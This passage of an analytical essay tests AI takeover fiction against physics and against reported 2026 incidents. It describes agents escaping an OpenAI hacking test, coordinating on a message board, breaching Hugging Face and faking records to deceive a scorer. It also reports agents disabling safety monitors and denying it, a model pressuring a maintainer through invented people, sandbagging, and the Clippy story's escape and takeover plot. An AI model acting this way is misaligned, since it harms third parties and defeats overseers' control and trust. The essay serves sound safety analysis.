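A story that holds up under this checking can support the claim that some kind of takeover is possible, that certain assumptions are compatible, or that a particular objection fails. A reader who had never considered the possibility might reasonably start to give it some probability, but needs other evidence to estimate how much. The best evidence for that estimate is about the essential steps, beginning with those that every route shares.

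The stories are no better as evidence about timing. Frost's film cuts the humans' speed advantage to a twentieth, and the humans still win in the same way. Branwen sets his story in "A.D. 20XX". Clippy wins within a month partly because it decides to hurry. If it had decided to hide, the same methods might have taken decades.

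## Testing the claim that a mind could learn physics from a few images

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not ahead of Newtonian mechanics. He thought a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. The claim about the apple is precise enough to check with school physics.

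In Newton's theory of gravity, masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In Einstein's general relativity, mass curves space and time instead of exerting a force, and a falling apple follows the straightest path through them. The two theories make almost identical predictions about how the apple falls.

### What the sentence claims

A machine could "have" general relativity in three senses. It could think of the theory, rank it high among possible explanations, or establish that it is true.

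Cleverness alone can't establish a theory. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist, points out that a consistent theory can describe a coherent universe that isn't ours. General relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) without being adjusted to fit. But astronomers had known about the drift for decades, so physicists also wanted to test a prediction of something new. Observers did this during a solar eclipse in 1919 by measuring how far starlight bends near the Sun.

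In April 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a 3,000-word reply to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had never said that a webcam could establish relativity, and titotal took him to mean that the machine would rank it high among possible theories. On this reading, the machine should rank Newtonian gravity near the top after seeing three frames of an apple, and should give general relativity a decent probability after seeing one frame each of an apple and some grass. titotal did not count merely producing the equations, because a monkey at a typewriter could do that without deducing anything.

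That is a little stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but requiring the mind only to think of the theory would be too weak. A perfect Solomonoff reasoner starts with every computable theory on its list, so the claim is true of it whatever the camera shows. The third frame matters only to a mind with limited computing power, which has to choose which theories to consider.

### Why the limit on information is so loose

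Solomonoff induction gives a program that is *K* bits long a starting weight of about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. Since a bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, picking out that program takes roughly *K* bits of evidence. One LessWrong reader guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write down, or about 8,000 bits. Three uncompressed frames from an ordinary high-definition webcam contain

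3 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 24 ≈ 149 million bits,

which is more than 18,000 times as many. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a limit on what anyone can deduce from finite data is no objection by itself.

But most of those bits have almost nothing to do with gravity. titotal gives the example of a photograph taken in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a Game Boy's. Yudkowsky had granted that a bit is useless if its correlation with the quantity is exactly zero. Correlations are rarely exactly zero, but weak ones provide very little information. A bit that matches the answer to a yes-or-no question 50.1% of the time instead of 50% carries about three millionths of a bit of information about that answer, so it takes around 350,000 independent bits like that to provide one full bit.

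A program that predicts the video needs the law of gravity, but also a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera that turns light into numbers in a certain order. Another LessWrong reader argued that these "bridge rules" would take far more bits than the laws. Solomonoff induction penalizes a bit of either equally, so it might assign a higher probability to a universe with messier laws and a simpler route to the pixels. Somebody replied that a megabyte should be enough for the bridge rules. That is about 8 million bits, a thousand times the guess for the laws but still well under the 149 million raw bits. Nobody in the exchange worked out how many of those raw bits remain after removing noise and repetition.

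The search is a bigger problem. There are 2<sup>8,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>2,408</sup>, different strings of 8,000 bits, compared with some 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Solomonoff induction requires running every program, including those that never finish, and no general method can tell a program that will never finish from one that is merely slow. A real superintelligence would need shortcuts. It might have very good ones, but they aren't part of the information argument.

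Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues have tested language models against an ideal of this kind, a system that predicts everything that isn't random. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), their results suggest that some newer models do worse than older ones. If so, progress on useful tasks needn't bring a system closer to the mathematical ideal, though we can learn little from this about a future superintelligence.

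### What three frames show

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second, its 1,080 rows of pixels cover one metre, and somebody drops the apple just as the first frame begins. By the third frame, the apple has fallen for 1/15 of a second, a distance of

½ × 9.81 × (1/15)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.022 metres.

Each pixel covers about 0.93 millimetres. The table compares what the camera could see with the effects that a physicist would need.

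| Effect over three frames | Distance | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from first frame to second | 5.4 mm | 6 |
| Fall from second frame to third | 16.3 mm | 18 |
| Difference between the two, which gives the acceleration | 10.9 mm | 12 |
| Extra fall because gravity is stronger lower down | 2.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> m | 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Relativistic correction, at 0.7 parts in a billion | 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> m | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
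| Pull of a second apple half a metre away | 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> m | 6 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |

Three positions give two velocities and one acceleration. If each position is uncertain by half a pixel, the acceleration is uncertain by about 10%, so it carries roughly three bits of information. The machine also has no scale for metres or seconds, so it can only express the acceleration as "12 pixels per frame per frame".

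The last three effects are smaller than an atom. Even a perfect camera wouldn't reveal the relativistic correction, because over such a short fall the correction would look like a very slightly different strength of gravity. To detect it, the machine would need the Earth's mass and radius from some other source.

The frames therefore can't favour one theory over the other. If *N* is Newton's theory and *G* is general relativity, then by Bayes's rule

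P(*G* given frames) / P(*N* given frames) = [P(frames given *G*) / P(frames given *N*)] × 2<sup>*K*<sub>*N*</sub> − *K*<sub>*G*</sub></sup>,

where each *K* is the length of the theory in bits. The fraction in square brackets is practically 1, so the odds after three frames are the same as the odds before the first. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to state, it starts out about a million times less likely and stays there. If it takes fewer, it was ahead all along. Whether the machine should take relativity seriously depends on which theory is simpler, and the apple contributes nothing to that.

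### Two apples and a spaceship

titotal goes further and argues that falling apples look like evidence against Newton. Two apples side by side fall at the same rate in the same direction, and not towards each other. To explain this by attraction between masses, the machine has to imagine an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

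titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space would take five days to collide. The calculation makes their acceleration about ten times too small, and the right answer is a little over a day. That doesn't rescue the webcam. A light breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force, and Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a draught-proof cage to measure the attraction between two objects in a room.

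The spaceship, which titotal offers as an alternative explanation to gravity, is a weaker example, because Einstein's theory began with the observation that nobody inside a closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. A machine that noticed this would have one of Einstein's clues. But it would need at least two different objects to see that they fall alike, and Yudkowsky's example has only one apple. Einstein also knew about the speed of light and could draw on centuries of experiments, and he still took eight years to get from that clue to the finished equations.

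titotal saves a trick for the end. The apple and grass in the post's illustrations were computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either theory from them. It's a good joke, but it proves less than titotal says. A reader replied that somebody must have made the picture, and that a machine could ask what sort of universe contains people who draw apples. That universe might well run on general relativity even if the drawing doesn't. The trick does show that a machine can't assume that everything it sees obeys the laws of the world outside.

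### The best replies

Several readers thought titotal had focused too much on the fall. A real picture also contains shadows, reflections, drops of water and perhaps the sky, from which a machine might work out that there is a large, distant light source and that light bends when it enters water. One reader suggested that the machine could reach relativity through light instead of gravity. It would infer Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism from optical effects and notice that they give light a fixed speed. That would lead it to Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, from which general relativity is a shorter step.

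This is the right place to look, because Einstein started from electromagnetism. But titotal replied that a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Physicists learned a great deal from spectra, which show how much light there is at each wavelength. Reconstructing a spectrum from three numbers requires a lot of prior knowledge that the machine lacks, including what the camera's filters do and that light has wavelengths.

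Others appealed to chemistry. One reader argued that apples and grass couldn't exist in a purely Newtonian world, since they depend on atoms and starlight. An enormously powerful mind could simulate many possible universes, see which produce life, and conclude that relativity and quantum mechanics are better candidates than Newtonian physics. This reply comes closest to what Yudkowsky meant by the theoretical limit. But the mind would have to simulate universes in enough detail to find out whether apples would grow in them, and nobody has suggested how a physically possible computer could do that.

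The strongest reply is that Newton's theory may not be inherently simpler than Einstein's. A reader pointed out that titotal treats Newton's theory as the default and asks for evidence before moving to Einstein's. But people may find Newton's simpler only because they learn flat geometry as children. To a mind that had spent lifetimes on the mathematics of curved spaces, Einstein's equations might look just as short. titotal answered that the equations become ugly when written out in full, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant downward acceleration. The reader thought this confused how fast a law is to compute with how short it is to state. General relativity is hard to simulate, but that doesn't determine how many symbols it takes to write down.

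titotal eventually agreed that relativity could count as simpler for somebody who knew everything Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations and the experiments on the speed of light. The machine with three frames doesn't know any of that. The reader, for his part, declined to defend the three frames, and said that Yudkowsky sometimes makes statements much stronger than his larger point needs.

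I think that is about right. A superintelligence might well have general relativity among its hypotheses, because it might have explored the mathematics before it saw anything. Seeing the apple would give it no reason to consider the theory more likely.

### Contests with made-up messages

The humans in Yudkowsky's story have an easier job than the webcam machine. They get whole grids of clean data and decades to study them, and they only have to find rules that predict the next grid. Readers have tried small versions of this task.

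Even working out the dimensions of an image from its bits can be hard. In 1974, astronomers at Arecibo sent 1,679 bits into space as an image 23 pixels wide and 73 tall. Science News notes that the image looks like a random mess if the rows have the wrong length. The senders left a clue by making both dimensions prime, so the bits fit only that rectangle or the same one turned on its side. The humans in Yudkowsky's story get no such clue, but they find the row length because each row nearly repeats the one before.

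In June 2022, some LessWrong members argued about whether their community treated intelligence as magic. One of them claimed that nobody could decode an arbitrary binary file without outside knowledge. Another member then posted a file of 2,095 numbers and gave everyone two weeks to work out, alone or together, what process had produced it.

The rule was short. The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a program reads it from the front. If the next two numbers, *x* and *y*, are both between −2 and 2, the program adds *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* to the end of the list and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds *x*/2 to the end and moves on one place. The first five numbers it adds are 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

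The contestants needed two days to work out how the file was generated. One guessed that each block of 64 bits was a number in a standard computer format, and the first few numbers were tidy enough to suggest the guess was right. Others noticed that some numbers were followed by their negatives. The winner saw that certain numbers were half of earlier ones, found the rest of the rule by trial and error, and wrote a program that reproduced the file exactly.

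The organizer took this as evidence of the power of intelligence but admitted that the contest had been too easy. The file used a format that every programmer knows and contained the system's entire history, whereas a real observer measures a small part of something much larger. The critic had excluded trivial formats from the start and was disappointed that the contest was so easy. Someone arguing with the critic brought up a file of pressure readings from a space telescope. The critic replied that a reader could find the pattern in the numbers but couldn't tell whether they came from one sensor or two, or whether they were in kilopascals or pounds per square inch.

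More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this. The critic explained that people who decode unknown files usually have the software that makes them, so they can experiment by changing one setting and seeing which bytes change. A mind that only watches a webcam can't experiment, and neither can the humans in the story until the aliens explain how to reply.

The critic later built a file too, with a photograph of a bismuth crystal inside an invented transmission format. The file had error-checking bits, an unusual number of bits per byte, an odd arrangement of colours and added noise. Somebody read it with the wrong number of bits per byte, skipped nearly all the data, and still saw a picture. The critic had expected that people would need to work out the format before they could see anything.

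This is better evidence for Yudkowsky than the two-day contest, because the person who built the file doubted that such decoding was possible. But the solver had seen photographs all their life and knew how human cameras and files work. Finding the picture also taught nobody any physics. One participant in the earlier argument had predicted that the best way to compress such a file would be to model the object and the light falling on it. The solver's special-purpose method compressed the data to 712,439 bytes, not counting headers, while a general-purpose program compressed a rearranged version to 713,248. The saving is about 0.1%, and the solver said that the method would contain no useful model of the crystal. An exact copy has to reproduce every speck of noise, so understanding the crystal hardly helps with compression.

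The organizer of the number contest then posted a much harder puzzle, *Challenge*, subtitled "A Much More Alien Message". Its file was made by a script about as long and complex as the solution to the earlier puzzle. The script uses only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The organizer said they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and nobody had posted a solution in the thread by May 2024.

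Few people may have tried the harder file, since it came so soon after the other contest, but comparing the two puzzles is still useful. Both rules are short, so by the information argument they should be about equally easy to find. In the two-day puzzle, each number depends on one or two earlier numbers, which lets people find the rule piece by piece. The harder file gives far fewer clues to parts of its rule. Encryption is an extreme case of this difficulty, because a short program and a short key can produce data that nobody can distinguish from noise. The laws of physics are closer to the easy puzzle in some respects, and people did find them one piece at a time, but they had experiments to separate the pieces.

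### Machines that rediscover physics

BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2* describes two programs that found physical laws in data. In 2009, one at Cornell University recovered Newton's second law of motion from a swinging pendulum, and in 2018, an "AI physicist" at MIT worked out the laws of simulated worlds from a bouncing ball. The article adds that a machine could find E=mc<sup>2</sup> only if somebody showed it objects behaving relativistically.

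When a LessWrong member offered the Cornell program as support for the apple claim, another objected that the researchers had solved most of the problem for it. They gave the program measured positions instead of video, chose a heavy pendulum so that air resistance hardly mattered, and programmed it to look for quantities that stay constant. Yudkowsky agreed that the program didn't support his claim and was mostly a rigged demonstration.

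El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since suggested training a model on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. The AI can ask for experiments, but the people running the test refuse any that would have been impossible at the time of the original discovery.

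Hassabis's test is easier than it sounds, because a model trained on everything up to 1911 would have the first half of Einstein's argument in its training data. Einstein published his special theory of relativity in 1905, and by 1911 he had begun to extend it to gravity and acceleration.

Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* on a project called Machina Mirabilis, in which an AI limited to knowledge from the early twentieth century failed to discover relativity and quantum physics. Berecki thinks such systems can produce plenty of hypotheses but lack the "scientific taste" to recognize a good one. One failure is weak evidence, especially since there is far less old text than new, which probably makes a model trained only on old text less capable.

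In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, expects language models to go on failing. He agrees with Yudkowsky that Einstein had very little data to work from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and astronomers explained the drift in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet called Vulcan. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error in Newton's theory and had no reason to replace it. Such a system would probably have explained Mercury's orbit by adding Vulcan, as the astronomers did.

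He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions. He also thinks it might detect the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time. But in his view it can't invent the new assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks Einstein invented them by imagining physical sensations, such as being in free fall, and that machines would need something similar.

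Zahavy's paper presents an argument without an experiment, and "structurally incapable" is a strong claim about systems that change every few months. If a model can find a contradiction between two theories, it has something to correct even when the observations all fit. His point about missing errors still applies to the webcam, because three frames would show no error in Newton's theory, and Yudkowsky's machine would have to prefer relativity for its elegance.

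Current models are very good at the deductive part. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day. Physicists first marked several of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. The problems tested known methods rather than the ability to make new discoveries. Astra and every other model failed the one problem that required finding the differential equation behind a given curve. Its ambiguous wording may have made it a bad question, but it was also the problem most similar to inferring physics from images of the apple.

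None of these tests reproduces Yudkowsky's case. A model trained on old books can draw on centuries of experiments, the mathematics of curved space and a language full of human ideas about force and motion, and its testers know there is something to find. Yudkowsky's machine has none of these advantages but is vastly more intelligent. If a model rediscovered relativity from the books of 1911, that would support Yudkowsky's account of Einstein and make the humans in the story more believable, but it wouldn't show how much physics a mind could learn from a few images of an apple.

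## Checking the Clippy story against research and real AI systems

Several commenters on *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* knew the fields Branwen had borrowed from and objected to particular steps in the plot. Branwen answered some of them at length. The plot can now also be checked against a real incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers.

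### One name for three things

nostalgebraist, the well-read commenter who couldn't work out how HQU's parts fit together, listed what was unclear. How many loops of search and learning sit inside one another? Does evolution produce the agents, or something else that produces them? Does one agent go through many tasks in a row and remember them?

Part of the trouble is that the story uses the name HQU for several different things. HQU is first a search that produces candidate programs, then any one of those candidates ("an HQU"), then a population of agents competing for computing time. After the overnight jump, it is a single agent with an "I". A reader can make sense of the plot by supposing that one candidate pulls ahead, gets most of the computing time and escapes. But Branwen claims that known methods would be enough, and that is hard to check if an expert reader can't diagram how the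 methods fit together.

The other dispute about HQU's design was narrower. Branwen writes that HQU learns "implicit tree search à la MuZero". MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and video games, uses ordinary code to run its tree search, in which each possible move branches into possible replies. The code calls the neural network at each step. An implicit search would happen inside the network, in one pass from input to output.

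A reader called LGS objected that the link led to a paper about explicit search. nostalgebraist thought the paper was more relevant than LGS suggested. During training, the explicit search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the algorithm then adjusts the network to choose those moves unaided. A network that learns to predict the results of a search well may have learned to do some searching itself. LGS answered that the paper didn't show that networks learn to do this, and offered to reconsider if the network could beat humans at Go with the explicit search switched off.

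That test wouldn't show whether a network looks ahead, since it could win on strong intuition alone or look a few moves ahead and still lose. The paper supports a weaker claim than Branwen's, that MuZero's network learns to imitate a search. The difference matters little to the story, because Clippy later runs explicit searches on its rented machines.

### Why HQU would want the reward

A reader raised a more serious objection, asking how HQU had become a system that maximizes expected reward. Reinforcement learning produces habits that have earned reward in the past. Working out the largest reward available anywhere and pursuing it is only one of the habits that could result.

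The same reader wondered how HQU could compare Clippy's reward with its own. In the story, HQU applies its own reward estimator to the ending it has imagined, so both figures are on the same scale. But the estimator was trained on ordinary tasks. If those tasks all gave rewards between 0 and 1, its training included nothing like a reward of a million, and its estimate for an unfamiliar situation might be huge or tiny. Branwen's plot depends on the estimator extending a pattern from training, that more control brings more reward, to a case far outside its training, because HQU would otherwise have no reason to leave. This could happen, particularly as HQU already understands that the reward is a piece of software.

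### The flaw in the currency

In the story, Clippy gets its first money from a fault in a "zero-knowledge" cryptocurrency. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so people using such a currency can prove that a payment adds up without revealing the amounts. The fault is in the currency's use of floating-point arithmetic, a method computers use for decimals that rounds the results.

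An anonymous commenter who worked with such proofs every day said that nobody uses floating point in them. Practical systems prove statements about whole numbers. With floating point, a proof that now takes about a second and fills tens of kilobytes might take minutes or hours and fill megabytes. Branwen replied that he had chosen the mistake deliberately, because cryptocurrency projects make absurd mistakes all the time. He pointed out that at least one used ternary numbers, although every computer uses binary. A developer might also welcome the inefficiency as cover for a hidden fault. In the current version of the story, Clippy later discovers that the designers were using it to hide one.

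The critic was right about normal practice, but Branwen's plot needs only one flawed cryptocurrency. The story also includes a second theft that could replace this one. When Clippy's funds run low on Sunday, it tricks employees of a game company and takes another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency.

### Fifty terabytes

The same critic, who had written programs for a supercomputer, called it absurd that HQU could spread itself over scattered cloud machines and come within five orders of magnitude of its original performance. If the critic is right, Clippy would run at less than 1/100,000 of HQU's speed.

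Branwen's figures allow a rough check. HQU's weights take up 50 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying them would take

(5 × 10<sup>13</sup> × 8) / 10<sup>9</sup> = 400,000 seconds,

or about four and a half days. At ten gigabits a second it would take eleven hours. HQU can therefore be gone before the researcher reaches the office only if its sandbox has a very fast line to the outside.

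If each outside computer has 24 gigabytes of memory for the model, one copy needs about 2,100 computers. Suppose each computer holds one slice of the network and sends its results to the next. If each transfer takes 30 milliseconds over the internet, a single trip through the network takes about a minute. Inside a data centre, where a transfer might take five microseconds, the same trip takes about a hundredth of a second. Delay alone makes one train of thought 6,000 times slower, which accounts for nearly four of the critic's five orders of magnitude.

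But delay slows each train of thought without reducing the total work the computers can do, because each can start on the next item as soon as it has handed one on, as on a production line. Branwen makes use of this in the story, where the first escaped copy runs "agonizingly slowly" and spends the stolen money on search, which splits easily into separate pieces. Later copies are shrunk to fit on single devices. The critic was right that HQU couldn't go on thinking as it had at MoogleBook, but the plot still works if many slow or simplified copies are good enough at finding flaws in software.

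The story's account of training is harder to defend. In the Sunday section, Branwen writes that poorly connected machines are a bad place to train a model from scratch, but on Tuesday the Clippæ start doing it anyway. In the Monday section, he writes that they need several hours to exchange each round of updates. If that means four hours, the two days before Clippy2 appears allow only twelve rounds, while developers usually train a large language model with tens of thousands of updates or more. Branwen gets around this by having the Clippæ invent a better training method. A superintelligence might well find one, but at this point the story no longer relies on known methods.

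Real developers have made some progress in training models on widely scattered machines. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained a model with ten billion weights on machines across three continents. Each site made many updates alone before sharing the results, which reduced communication. The owners had volunteered these machines, which had data-centre chips. If each of HQU's weights takes two bytes, HQU has 25 trillion weights, 2,500 times as many as Prime Intellect's model, and Clippy2 is a thousand times larger than HQU.

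### An exam with impossible questions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

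Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents on a server that supplied them all with software packages. They turned the server into a message board. When one agent found the board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

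About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents found working credentials left exposed on the internet, used them, and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. In under thirteen hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They downloaded four private collections of code and some internal data.

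Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained illegitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

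Clippy makes a similar mistake when it rushes to escape a hunt that nobody has begun. In both cases the system overestimates its overseers, which makes it more dangerous. These agents thought someone was watching and put a lot of work into deceiving the watcher, although designers often hope that an AI will behave if it thinks it is being watched.

### What the copies wanted

The story and the incident are most alike in their reward hacking. HQU aims to control the computers that set its reward, and OpenAI's agents aimed to fool the program that marked their tests. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed an interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% faked small parts of it. When the agents gave a reason, it was always to trick the automatic scorer rather than a person.

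They differed from HQU in other ways. They were trying to pass a test, and none of the plans METR describes involves securing a reward forever. Some also did things likely to lower their own scores. One agent, which handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their runs. The recruiters pressed these agents to try experiments that would probably ruin the agents' own tasks but teach the others something. Many agreed, though some already thought they couldn't pass and so had little to lose. Still, an agent that cared only about its own reward, as HQU does, would have had no reason to help.

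*That Alien Message* and the Clippy story both assume that a large group of minds would stay united. The incident offers some real evidence on this. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, but more than 90% of the 533 established members of the board quickly joined the attack, even though they recognized that it was outside their task and unethical. They also quarrelled and got in one another's way. They had an unusually good reason to work together, since a general way of cheating the scorer would have helped them all. Copies with competing aims might have behaved very differently. Even 1,200 agents are at most 6% of the tens of thousands of agents in total, though the rest may never have found the board.

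These figures are less exact than they look. The three investigators couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they used AI tools for much of the work, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. They also had no mandate to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another during training since 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and said the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new message board.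 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data were safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and the two companies realized that they had probably been investigating the same incident.

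In Branwen's story, MoogleBook misses the escape because its alarms don't go off and it has no auditors. At OpenAI, the alarms went off and people investigated, but each time they treated the problem as smaller than it was. They acted more like the managers in charge of LevAIthan, who get a clear warning and start a second round of checks.

By this stage of the story, Clippy is out of reach because it has copied itself onto machines that MoogleBook doesn't own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not done that. They left only a small program on its machines, which fetched instructions. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every coordinator METR had identified, and the attack soon faded. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. By 25 July, OpenAI had halted all training and use of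 the model mainly responsible, which it could do because the agents were still running on its own computers.

On 19 July, after the earlier agents had been shut down, agents using a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier ones had left in storage and used them to regain an administrator's powers inside OpenAI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI as well", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI gives a narrower account, in which the agents took over parts of its research systems without affecting customers' data or its products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the narrower account, but it has published much more detail than Russell gave.

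On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. In the Clippy story, governments limit compute after an earlier warning shot, the FluttershAI incident, but HQU comes in below the limit. In response to the real incident, OpenAI has agreed to give four outside groups, including METR, access to its models and records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That would help with a problem like the one in July, when information existed but didn't reach the right people. The agreement doesn't cover systems at companies that haven't signed one, and in Branwen's plot the danger comes from a run that nobody thinks is worth watching.

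### Other systems, other tests

Other companies besides OpenAI had such incidents. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) mentions a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In that study, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

In another of the institute's tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it invented several people and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting harmful code. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the model very hard to redirect once it had started, even after it learned that it was dealing with real people. After this test, Clippy's use of fake faces on video calls to sales staff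 no longer seems far-fetched. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave as Mythos 5 did.

In October, agents at OpenAI switched off or removed monitoring tools during two coding jobs, and one of them then denied it, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. One of the two had been told not to send chat messages and seems to have concluded that it should turn off safety alerts too. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring.

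In all of these cases, people built the agents, gave them tools and set their goals, and some of those goals almost invited trouble. In October, Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the real website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the problem set. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account of the episode, some agents that had been moved to a local copy of the site noticed the switch and got back to the original. Epoch AI spotted the agents and set up a channel for them to talk to its staff. HQU had ordinary tasks and no instruction to keep going, and it formed the plan to escape by itself.

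The number of incidents is a poor guide to danger because some are more silly than dangerous. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, which marked it as spam. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 cases of "loss of control", but that is one side's claim, and the total doesn't show how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face.

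The public record also includes only incidents that someone noticed, and no company can fill that gap. A system that escaped and stayed hidden, as Clippy might have done if it had chosen to wait, wouldn't be in the record. It therefore can't show what proportion of escapes are discovered.

### A jump that nobody sees

No network as small as HQU is publicly known to have made a similar overnight leap. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's main models. OpenAI had deliberately trained the attacking model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, though it was better at both than the company had prepared for.

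Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities and announce the results. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking and "High" for its ability to improve AI systems. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for improving AI systems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting this.

The same tests give some reason to doubt future ones. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi worries that models might hold back their real abilities. In Branwen's story, an average over many tasks hides HQU's leap. A model that did badly on purpose would hide such a leap more thoroughly. Yudkowsky's humans, who pretend to be stupid, illustrate this better than HQU does.

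During training, OpenAI missed a habit in its agents rather than a leap in ability. The July agents had trained during the weeks when the first message boards and the unintended internet access were available. When OpenAI closed the old board, the agents soon found a way to make another. OpenAI's report doesn't establish how much they had learned from those earlier weeks. If they did learn to look for one another then, this is the nearest real counterpart to HQU's night, since a system picked up a dangerous way of solving problems while the people in charge didn't understand what it was doing.

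### Seven steps compared

| Step in the Clippy story | Nearest real case by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts outside its test environment | OpenAI's agents reached the internet and another company's computers | Match |
| Many copies coordinate | About 1,200 agents shared a message board | Match, though with quarrels and separate memories |
| A model breaks into computers by itself | The attack on Hugging Face | Match, but during a hacking test with safeguards off |
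| Training over the open internet | Prime Intellect's model, on volunteered data-centre chips | Weak match, at a far smaller scale |
| A small run jumps in ability and nobody notices | Agents picked up unwanted habits in training | Mismatch on the jump, partial match on the failure to notice |
| The system escapes detection | Early signs went without a full response for ten weeks | Partial match, ending in containment |
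| Physical takeover | None known | No match |

The three clear matches show that AI systems can do things that many readers in 2022 would have seen as plot conveniences. They don't confirm the whole chain, because a takeover would require one system to complete all seven steps in order without anyone stopping it.

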